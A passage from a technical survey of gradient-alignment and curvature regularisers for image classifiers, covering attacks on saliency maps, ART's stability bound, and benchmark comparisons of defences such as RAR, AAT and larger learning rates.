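Matching the gradients pixel by pixel contributed little on its own. On CIFAR-100 with a CIFAR-10 teacher, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 3.9% with the squared difference alone, 16.0% with the discriminator alone, and 21.7% with both. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, later found the same weakness in a student that already trained on perturbed images. Matching the student's gradients directly to those of a robust teacher raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.8% to 25.3% at best. Giving the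 matching term more weight brought the gradients closer but harmed classification.

Their alternative compares outputs on either side of the image. If $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation and $f$ is the network's output, then for a nearly linear network

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x - \delta) \approx 2\,\nabla_x f(x) \cdot \delta$$

Training the student to reproduce the teacher's difference therefore matches their gradients along the direction of attack, without double backpropagation. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 28.8%, and the cosine between the two networks' gradients rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Replacing the teacher's difference with zero, which only flattens the student's output, gave at most 26.0%. So the teacher's gradients contain useful information, but this method cannot isolate the effect of alignment because it also trains the student's outputs at perturbed images.

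All of these transfer experiments share a limitation. A student that matched its teacher's logit gradients at every possible image would be nearly the same classifier, because its logits could differ from the teacher's only by constants. Its robustness would show that matching gradients is a good way to copy a robust function, but not that meaningful-looking gradients make a classifier robust, since the teacher had already been adversarially trained. Ganz and colleagues exclude robust teachers from their experiments for this reason.

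### Class directions in image generation

A gradient that points toward a class is more directly useful in image generation. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model adds a classifier's gradient to its own score at each step, so that noise gradually becomes a picture of the chosen class. Adding the two gradients follows from Bayes' rule, but the picture will be poor if the classifier's gradient is misleading.

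Chao and colleagues found that ordinary training does not reliably produce the right gradient. On a small two-dimensional dataset, the error in the classifier's gradient grew during training even as its cross-entropy fell. They added a squared-error term that trains the gradient to match the true one in both length and direction. Their classifier takes noisy images as input, so it doesn't need Ganz and colleagues' assumption about clean and noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 4.10 to 2.25.

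Two more recent papers use related losses. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) treats the diffusion model as an implicit classifier and uses the resulting class direction to train the generator rather than a classifier. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses a regulariser to train a guidance network so that its input gradient matches the score of images people prefer. This is close to Ganz and colleagues' diffusion target, with preference in place of class.

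Other recent work still gets its class directions from adversarial training. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find realistic changes that would alter a prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* trains its guiding classifier on PGD attacks instead of adding an alignment loss.

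## Attacks on the saliency map, and the argument that alignment stops them

ART is the only regulariser described so far that was designed mainly to stop attackers from changing the saliency map. Its inventors support it with a mathematical bound, under which a gradient close to the image cannot change much when the image barely changes. The bound is correct, but it protects the map only if the alignment is very strong. Other researchers attribute unstable maps to curvature and try to reduce the curvature instead.

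### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attribution attack changes the image slightly so that the saliency map changes a lot and the predicted class stays the same. If $A(x)$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures the difference between two maps, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(A(x+\delta),\, A(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$$

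The attacker can choose $D$ to suit the purpose.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tried three choices of $D$. They scaled each map so that its scores added up to 1, so an attack had to move importance from some pixels to others. Their top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ originally most important pixels. The mass-center attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible. The third attack raises the total score of a region that the attacker picks. In one example, it moved the focus of the map from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

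All three attacks work like PGD, except that each step increases $D$ instead of the training loss. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps, then chose the image with the largest $D$ among those the network still assigned to the original class. Since a ReLU network gives no useful second derivatives, they computed the steps on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested 512 ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network. Even randomly shifting every colour value up or down by 8 out of 255 left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The top-k and mass-center attacks did much more damage to the saliency maps. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient but was still vulnerable.

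Having to keep the predicted class unchanged limits the attacker little. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the map fastest was usually almost perpendicular to the one that changed the class score fastest. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two weaknesses seem largely unrelated.

The 2019 paper *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* went further and made the map match a target of the attacker's choice, $A^t$. The attacker minimises

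$$\|A(x+\delta) - A^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network's whole output and $\gamma$ sets how strictly to preserve it. The researchers gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and turned another map into a written message saying that it had been manipulated. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six ways of making maps, with a few thousand steps per image. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was only about 0.001. A user who checked every class's score would therefore see almost nothing wrong.

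### Measuring the change

Researchers usually report two measures of similarity between the original and attacked maps. Top-k intersection is the percentage of the original map's $k$ most important pixels that are still in the top $k$ after the attack. Kendall's tau compares the full rankings. It is the number of pixel pairs whose order is unchanged minus the number whose order has reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

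Suppose that a row of four pixels has importance scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and consider two attacks on it:

| Map | Scores | Top-2 intersection | Kendall's tau | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 2.0 |
| First attack | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 50% | 0 | 2.6 |
| Second attack | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 100% | 0.33 | 2.2 |

The first attack makes the last pixel the most important. This reverses three of the six pairs, so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. The second attack reverses two pairs but leaves the same two pixels on top, so top-2 intersection is unchanged.

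Neither measure accounts for pixel position. If every thin bright line in a map moved sideways by one pixel, top-k intersection could drop close to zero even though a viewer would see much the same picture. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass best matched how much the map seemed to have changed.

### ART's bound

Singh and colleagues start from the change in the correct class's logit gradient, $g$. Adding and subtracting the two images gives

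$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x) - x\big] + \delta$$

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le \|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \|g(x) - x\| + \|\delta\|$$

The first two terms on the right are both distances between a gradient and the image at which it is computed. Let $M$ be the largest such distance anywhere within the attacker's budget. Neither term can exceed $M$, and the last term cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, so

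$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le 2M + \varepsilon$$

If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, $M$ is small and the map cannot change much.

The bound can be loose because "close" here depends on length as well as direction. Suppose a classifier's gradient is (0.01, 0.005) everywhere, and the image is (0.8, 0.4). The gradient points in the same direction as the image, and no attack can alter the map because the gradient is constant. But the distance between the gradient and the image is 0.88, so the bound allows a change of 1.77 plus the budget.

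A fairer test scales both the gradient and the image to length 1. Two unit vectors with a cosine of $c$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. If the cosine is at least $c$ everywhere in the neighbourhood, and we neglect the small change in the image itself, two maps can be at most

$$2\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

apart. The greatest possible distance between unit vectors is 2. Neglecting the image's own change is reasonable: for a CIFAR-10 image with typical colour values around 0.5, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 turns the image by less than 4 degrees.

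If the cosine is 0.9 everywhere, the limit is 0.89, so the original and attacked maps have a cosine of at least 0.6. This guarantee is useful, but it still permits a visible change. Lin and colleagues' three-layer version of GFA reached an average cosine of 0.54 on test images. At that value the limit is 1.92 out of a possible 2, which rules out almost nothing. Even this comparison favours GFA, because the bound needs the lowest cosine in the neighbourhood, and 0.54 is an average on unperturbed images.

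Using angles instead of distances tightens the limit a little. A gradient whose cosine with the image is 0.54 is 57 degrees away from it, so two such gradients on opposite sides of the image could be 115 degrees apart. The cosine between the two maps is guaranteed to be positive only if every gradient is within 45 degrees of the image, which means a cosine above 0.71.

The bound also shows only that alignment can be enough for stability, not that it is necessary. A linear classifier's gradient never changes, so its map is perfectly stable even if the gradient is perpendicular to the image. A stable map is therefore not evidence of an aligned one.

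ART's training loss also differs from the bounded quantity, because it can be fairly low even when neither class's gradient matches the image well. ART searches the neighbourhood for the worst alignment, as the bound requires, but only briefly and only around training images.

Singh and colleagues' main tests also attack Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Most of that path lies outside the neighbourhood the bound covers. This would not matter in a ReLU network without biases, where dimming an image leaves its logit gradients unchanged, but practical networks have biases. So if ART's maps are stable, the bound only partly explains why.

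### Curvature as the cause

The other account begins with the change in the gradient rather than its target. For a small perturbation,

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class's score.

The 2019 paper on targeted attacks explains this geometrically. All the images that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is sharply bent, moving a short way along it turns the gradient while keeping the score constant. The paper proves that, in a softplus network, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature of the surface multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface.

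Aligning the gradient at a single image does nothing to limit $H$. Take the score

$$z(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 50(x_2 - 0.4)^2$$

At the image (0.8, 0.4), the squared term contributes nothing and the gradient is (0.8, 0.4), which matches the image exactly. Darkening the second pixel by 0.03, within the usual budget of 8/255, changes the gradient to (0.8, −2.6). This rotates it by 99 degrees, while the score moves only from 0.80 to 0.83. The first pixel was twice as bright as the second in the original map, but the second is now more than three times as bright as the first. Replacing 50 with any other number would leave the alignment at (0.8, 0.4) perfect, so a penalty on alignment measured only at that image is the same whether the map is stable or unstable.

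ART would catch this case because it searches for nearby points with poor alignment, and the cosine at the darkened image is −0.13. Edge regularisation, GFA and the class-direction penalties all use unperturbed training images, so ART's argument doesn't extend to them. These methods may still make maps more stable, but only if training on many separate images happens to smooth the gradient between them.

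Alignment throughout a neighbourhood does limit the curvature. Suppose the gradient is an exact multiple of the image at every point in the neighbourhood. Moving at right angles to the image then leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on the image's length, and the gradient can turn only as far as the image turns. This is a severe restriction, because any two images of the same length then get the same score. A network could satisfy it in small regions around isolated training images but not over all realistic images.

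A bound on curvature limits how quickly the gradient can change, so halving the attacker's budget halves the limit on the change. Imperfect alignment instead limits the total change in the gradient's direction, and this limit is almost the same for a tiny budget as for a larger one. For example, a ReLU network can switch abruptly between two gradients that are 50 degrees apart, each with a cosine of about 0.9 with the image. The curvature at the switch is infinite, but the alignment limit still holds.

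Ghorbani and colleagues also used curvature to explain why large images are more vulnerable. For a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curved function, $S = q(w \cdot x)$, they showed that the relative change in each pixel's importance can grow with the number of pixels. However, the gradient of this model is always a multiple of $w$, so every pixel's importance changes by the same factor and the map stays the same once it is scaled for display. Changing the displayed map requires a network with several such units, whose contributions change by different amounts. Their experiments do support the conclusion about size, since CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the much larger ImageNet ones.

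### Penalties on curvature

If curvature is the cause, the direct remedy is to penalise it during training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add the squared Frobenius norm of $H$, the sum of its squared entries, to the loss. Computing this exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They estimate it instead:

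1. Draw a vector $v$ of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the inner product of $v$ with the gradient.
3. Differentiate the result with respect to the image, which gives $Hv$.
4. Use the squared length of $Hv$ as the penalty.

In the example above, the only nonzero entry of $H$ is 100, so $Hv$ is $(0, 100v_2)$. Its squared length is $10{,}000\,v_2^2$, which averages to 10,000, the squared Frobenius norm of $H$.

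Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that smaller weights and smoother activations lower an upper bound on the curvature. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with the penalty, weight decay and softplus with $\beta = 10$, and compared it with a ReLU network trained without the penalty or weight decay. After they added noise to the images, the correlation between the original and resulting gradient maps averaged 0.73 for the softplus network and 0.32 for the ReLU network. For Integrated Gradients, the averages were 0.82 and 0.53.

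This test used random noise, and a map can pass it and still be easy to attack. If $H$ is large in only one of 3,072 directions, random noise has on average about 1/55 of its length in that direction, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation there.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, aim at the worst direction. They show that, for small perturbations, the L2 change in the gradient is at most the budget times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalises this eigenvalue for the training loss. In a ReLU network, the matrix is

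$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the logit gradients and $p$ lists the class probabilities. Its largest eigenvalue can be found from a much smaller matrix with one row per class, so the method is cheap.

The formula includes only the curvature that the softmax adds. It leaves out the jumps in $W$ as units switch on and off, which make a ReLU network's logit maps unstable. For two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_A p_B\|\nabla_x z_A - \nabla_x z_B\|^2$. This value is 0.89 for the linear two-pixel classifier from the first section, although no attack can change its maps. Multiplying its logits by ten reduces the penalty to 0.003 by making the classifier more confident, again without changing the maps. The penalty therefore acts more like one on gradient size, weighted by the network's uncertainty.

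The curvature penalty still helped in practice. Wang and colleagues ran the top-k attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images with L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Their saliency map was the gradient multiplied by the image. Averaged over the budgets, the cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps was about 0.77 with ordinary training, 0.82 with adversarial training and 0.85 with the curvature penalty. A method that attacks Integrated Gradients during training reached 0.96, but its accuracy on the training images was only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for the curvature penalty.

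However, the comparison with adversarial training is unfair. Adversarial training was given an L2 budget of 0.25 on pixel values up to 255, or about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network trained on almost unperturbed images. Wang and colleagues themselves noticed that adversarial training gave much more stable maps when they used pixel values from 0 to 1.

### Shrinking the gradient instead of steadying it

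In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out a flaw in any penalty based on the L2 change in the gradient. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100 divides every logit, gradient and second derivative by 100. The L2 change and the curvature fall by the same factor, but the predicted class and the displayed map stay the same.

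In the curved example above, the gradient would go from (0.008, 0.004) to (0.008, −0.026). It would still turn by 99 degrees but move by only 0.03 instead of 3. Cross-entropy partly discourages this rescaling, because smaller logits make correct predictions less confident. But a network can still lower the penalty partly by shrinking its gradients. In one toy network that Joo and colleagues trained, the L2 distance between two nearby gradients was small, but they pointed in very different directions.

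They therefore measure the change in direction, $\tfrac12(1 - \cos)$, and prove that for a small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ it is at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|H\|_F}{\|\nabla_x z(x+\delta)\|}$$

The curvature therefore matters only relative to the gradient's length, and rescaling changes both by the same factor. Rescaling does not change ART's loss either, because that loss also compares only directions.

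Joo and colleagues add two terms to the training loss, one for the L2 change in the gradient and one for the change in its direction, both measured between the image and a randomly perturbed copy. Their method, which they call local gradient alignment, aligns the gradient at the image with the gradient at the perturbed copy, rather than with the image itself. It needs much less computation than ART because it doesn't search for the worst perturbation.

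The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All four versions use softplus with a $\beta$ of 3. The third column gives the average cosine similarity between maps before and after random noise of up to 16/255. For the last two columns, the researchers revealed the image's pixels in order of importance and averaged the probability of the correct class as they went. The first of these columns uses the order from the original map, and the second uses the order from a map changed by a targeted attack at 2/255.

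| Training | Clean accuracy | Cosine under noise | Original map | Attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| Estimated curvature penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| L2 change | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| L2 change and direction | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |

The attack lowered the score by 9.1 points with cross-entropy alone, 8.3 with the curvature penalty and 4.5 with the combined method. Estimating curvature at the image therefore did little to limit the damage, though it improved the original map. Comparing gradients at points some distance apart worked better, perhaps because it detects changes that the second derivatives at one point miss. The methods ranked in the same order on the cosine under noise on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which rose from 0.790 with cross-entropy alone to 0.942 with the combined method.

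A separate line of work aims to protect the pixel ranking rather than the gradient's values (*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, 2022). This is closer to what the usual tests measure, since top-k intersection and Kendall's tau depend only on rankings.

### Stability from a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a network can get much of this stability without any penalty. They instead raise the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes when it adjusts the weights.

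The argument begins with the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum where the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, the curvature is $\lambda$, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. With a curvature of 10, training at a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum, while a rate of 0.25 multiplies $w$ by −1.5 at each step. Training at a large rate can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat.

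Mehrpanah and colleagues then prove, under certain conditions, that solutions found with a larger learning rate also have lower expected curvature with respect to the image. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that the loss is smooth, which ReLU networks don't satisfy. It also assumes that a certain ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. The ratio compares the size of each layer's input with the size of the layer's weights and with how sensitive that input is to the image. The result depends heavily on the assumption about this ratio, so the theory makes the effect plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

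They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured instability as the largest distance an attack can produce between two maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the network's output. Its maximum is 2, as in the unit-vector version of ART's bound. The maps show the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability rather than its logit.

| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, instability | Vision transformer, accuracy | Vision transformer, instability |
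|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

On the ResNet-50, a larger learning rate made the maps about as stable as a penalty on gradient size did, with roughly a quarter of the compute. If we ignore the penalty for output changes, the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 corresponds to a rise in the cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps from about 0.81 to 0.995. Results varied widely around these averages, though, and the vision transformer had little room to improve.

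The last row shows a problem with a popular shortcut, computing the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. The 2019 paper on targeted attacks recommended this with a small $\beta$. The swap made the maps harder to manipulate, and the original network could still make the predictions. In the 2026 test, the same kind of swap gave perfectly stable maps on the ResNet-50 but reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so a map from such a copy would explain a network that can't classify images.

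The benefit of a larger learning rate did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how much each part of the image contributes to the network's internal averages. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger rate concentrated these weights on fewer parts of the image, which allowed an attacker to change them more. Removing the softmax that makes the weights add up to 1 restored the benefit, but requires training a network from scratch.

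They did not test ART, and their "explicit curvature" baseline penalises the gradient's size rather than its second derivatives, so the results don't show how a larger learning rate compares with the methods above. Accuracy on the ResNet-50 also rose by six points with the larger rate, which suggests that the ordinary baseline was poorly tuned. If the networks in earlier comparisons differed in learning rate as well as in their regulariser, the learning rate alone could account for a large difference in how stable their maps are.

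## How far aligned saliency maps hold up under attack

ART's mathematical bound protects a saliency map only if the alignment is very strong everywhere near the image, so the evidence for ART comes mainly from experiments. In its inventors' tests, ART usually kept maps more stable than adversarial training did. The size of the advantage depends on the dataset, the kind of map and the attack settings. When another group retrained ART, it did very well on one dataset and poorly on another.

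### ART's own tests

In 2020, Singh and colleagues ran Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on 1,000 random test images from each dataset, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and computed the maps with Integrated Gradients. The table shows how much of the original map remained after the attack. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Flower contains photographs of 17 kinds of flower.

| Dataset | Top-k, ordinary | Top-k, adversarial | Top-k, ART | Tau, ordinary | Tau, adversarial | Tau, ART |
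|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69% | 93% | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| SVHN | 60% | 40% | 61% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GTSRB | 69% | 86% | 92% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

ART did best by far on CIFAR-10. On Flower, it was about level with adversarial training. On SVHN, ART kept no more of the top pixels than an ordinary network did, though it preserved the full pixel ranking better. Adversarial training made the top pixels on SVHN easier to change.

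Top-k intersection also depends on the kind of map. With plain gradients on CIFAR-10, it was 14% for the ordinary network, 55% for adversarial training and 76% for ART, all well below the figures for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, which the attack can barely change. Some of ART's 93% with Integrated Gradients therefore probably comes from the map method rather than the training.

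ART's lead over adversarial training shrank to three percentage points (48% against 45%) with GradSHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients that averages over randomly chosen baselines. The random baselines alone may make two maps differ, which would hide part of the effect of training.

Singh and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, using the maps of other test images as targets. ART kept 71% of the top pixels and the adversarially trained network 32%, with tau at 0.65 and 0.36 respectively. ART's lead was wider than under the untargeted attack, but both networks did much worse. The untargeted attack should have done at least as much damage, because it can change the map in any way, including toward the target. Unless the targeted attack had a larger budget, the untargeted one missed many stronger perturbations, and the 93% measured under it is only an upper limit on ART's stability.

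### Penalising the change in the map

Chen and colleagues had introduced an earlier defence, Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), in 2019. It has no target image and instead penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients map. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta;\, x)\|_1$$

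where the baseline for Integrated Gradients is the original image $x$ instead of a black one. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in the output, but in the L1 norm opposite changes can't cancel. In the two-pixel classifier, brightening the first pixel by 0.01 and darkening the second by 0.03 leaves class A's logit, $3x_1 + x_2$, unchanged. The two scores are 0.03 and −0.03, and the penalty is 0.06.

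The worst perturbation changes both pixels by $\varepsilon$, which gives a penalty of $4\varepsilon$. This equals the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient, so for small budgets RAR is close to a penalty on gradient size. Like L-infinity adversarial training, it should favour sparse maps. One version, IG-SUM-NORM, also trains the classifier on the perturbed images.

The Flower results in ART's published comparison don't justify preferring ART to RAR, because they appear to come from networks of different sizes. ART kept 80% of the top pixels and RAR kept 66%, but ART used a large wide ResNet, while the RAR figure matches one for a smaller ResNet in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020). Adversarial training kept 56% on the smaller network, ten points less than RAR, and 81% on the large one, one point more than ART.

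Ivankay and colleagues generalised RAR to work with any differentiable map and any smooth measure of dissimilarity, and built two methods from this framework. Adversarial attributional training (AAT) searches for a perturbation that lowers the Pearson correlation between the original and perturbed Integrated Gradients maps, then trains the network to raise that correlation. It still computes the classification loss on clean images. AdvAAT searches for a perturbation that damages both the map and the prediction, and trains the network to resist both effects.

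### Retraining ART

Ivankay and colleagues also retrained ART on three datasets that its inventors had not used. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet. Each cell in the table shows top-k intersection and tau for Integrated Gradients, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Restricted ImageNet |
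|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43%, 0.10 | 43%, 0.20 | 8%, 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 52%, 0.19 | 71%, 0.58 | 81%, 0.78 |
| ART | 52%, 0.40 | 48%, 0.60 | 92%, 0.86 |
| AAT | 76%, 0.72 | 80%, 0.82 | 91%, 0.78 |
| AdvAAT | 77%, 0.73 | 81%, 0.82 | 90%, 0.79 |

ART's advantage over adversarial training clearly held up on Restricted ImageNet, but on Fashion-MNIST the share of top pixels it kept was 23 points lower than adversarial training's. Ivankay and colleagues copied ART's published results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so their 93% for CIFAR-10 is not a second measurement.

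They blame the weak results on black pixels, which fill much of both MNIST datasets. A black pixel has a value of zero and adds nothing to the inner product of image and gradient, so they argue that ART doesn't constrain the gradient there. This can't be the full explanation, because ART uses cosine similarity, which also depends on the gradient's size at black pixels. For the image (1, 0), whose second pixel is black, the gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and (3, 0) has a cosine of 1, so ART does push the gradient toward zero at black pixels.

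Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 raised ART's figures only slightly, to 58% on MNIST and 50% on Fashion-MNIST. Ivankay and colleagues point out that both pixel scales are arbitrary.

The comparison also favours AAT and AdvAAT because they were trained against an attack with the same number of steps, step size and smoothing as the test attack. ART was trained against perturbations that worsen its alignment loss, which is a different objective.

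Networks trained with AAT kept most of their saliency map under attacks that preserved the predicted class, but an attacker could easily change the prediction itself. On Restricted ImageNet, they kept 91% of the top pixels, while their accuracy under PGD was 0.02%. On MNIST, their accuracy under attack was zero.

### Concentrating the map

Sarkar and colleagues (2021) have a different objection to using the image as the target. Matching the image draws the saliency map away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or the background contains bright pixels. They assume instead that a good map for the correct class is concentrated on a few pixels, and that the map for the highest-scoring wrong class should be spread evenly.

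Their first regulariser applies a softmax across the pixels of each Integrated Gradients map, so that the scores add up to 1. It then compares each result with $U$, which gives every pixel the same share:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_r) - \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_y)$$

Here $P_y$ comes from the correct class's map and $P_r$ from the rival's. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. For example, if an image has four pixels, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the correct class and 0.25 each for the rival, the loss is 0 − 0.43 = −0.43. Swapping the two maps would make it +0.43.

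The term rewards concentration anywhere in the image, including the background. It may also be very weak. The scores come from class probabilities, so by completeness they sum to at most 1. If an MNIST map gave one pixel a score of 1 and the other 783 a score of 0, the softmax of those scores would still be nearly uniform, and the loss would fall by only about 0.001. A stronger effect requires large positive and negative scores that cancel.

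If a perturbation lowers a pixel's score, the other regulariser adds a penalty equal to the size of the change, but if it raises the score, the penalty is the change times the original score. A pixel with a score of 0.4 therefore adds 0.1 to the loss if its score falls by 0.1, but only 0.04 if it rises by 0.1. This is meant to protect pixels that were already important. But a pixel whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.41 adds only 0.004, although it may displace one of the most important pixels, which is the goal of a top-k attack.

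The method still gave the best maps in Sarkar and colleagues' tests, which used one network design per dataset. The table gives the median top-k intersection in per cent.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Flower | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6 | 39.0 | 8.1 | 54.2 |
| Adversarial | 62.6 | 46.1 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| RAR | 72.5 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Both regularisers | 81.0 | 81.5 | 69.5 | 77.2 |

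On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Flower, using either regulariser alone came within five points of using both. All versions also trained on images from the same attack, which raises the classification loss and changes the saliency map at the same time. Training on these images may account for much of the gain.

Using the same large network as ART, Sarkar and colleagues reached 95.5% on Flower, compared with 79.8% for ART. On GTSRB the two were almost equal, at 92.1% and 92.0%. ART's code was not public, so Sarkar and colleagues used its published results instead of retraining it. Those results are averages, while their own are medians, which a few badly damaged maps hardly affect. This difference may explain part of the gap on Flower.

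They also asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object in the picture. The table shows the share of votes for each.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | RAR | Both regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| GTSRB | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Flower | 0% | 30% | 70% |

With ten voters, the lead on MNIST is one person. Only the result on Flower is at all convincing.

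### Stable maps that miss the object

Two of the same researchers soon reported the opposite weakness in RAR. *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, a 2022 workshop paper by Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, shows RAR maps that barely changed under attack but did not follow the object. Maps from adversarially trained networks followed the object but changed easily under attack. All ten people who looked at RAR maps agreed they were not aligned with the object.

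The researchers suspect that penalising changes in the saliency map pushes a network toward a degenerate solution, in which the gradient and its derivatives are close to zero. The maps are then sparse, mostly black and very stable. This fits RAR's similarity to an L1 penalty on the gradient.

The researchers propose penalising the squared distance between the network's saliency map and that of an adversarially trained teacher. They also propose a score that multiplies the map's stability by its similarity to a reference map. On Flower, using this score lowers RAR's top-k result from 66% to 34%, while the result for adversarial training stays at 56%. But the reference map comes from the adversarially trained network, so that network has perfect similarity by definition.

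In a fairer test, Gali and colleagues used the flower outlines that come with the dataset to keep only the part of each map inside the outline, then compared it with the full map. The top-k intersection was 98.5% for RAR and 99.0% for adversarial training, so by this test both put nearly all of their most important pixels on the flower. Some other figures are also unreliable. For example, RAR's combined score for tau on Flower is 0.81, but it can't be higher than the stability score of 0.80, because the combined score is the stability score multiplied by a similarity of at most 1.

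The example images show that a stable map can miss the object, but there is only weak evidence that RAR's maps usually do. The two small human studies also gave conflicting results. In the earlier one, three people preferred RAR's maps on Flower and nobody preferred those from adversarial training.

### How the tests can mislead

Results from different papers are hard to compare because their attacks differ. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training kept 46% of the top pixels in Sarkar and colleagues' test and 71% in Ivankay and colleagues', a larger gap than most of those between defences. Both groups used a small network with two convolutional layers and an attack budget of 0.1. But Sarkar and colleagues ran 100 attack steps and counted the top 100 pixels, while Ivankay and colleagues ran seven steps from each of three starts and counted the top 50.

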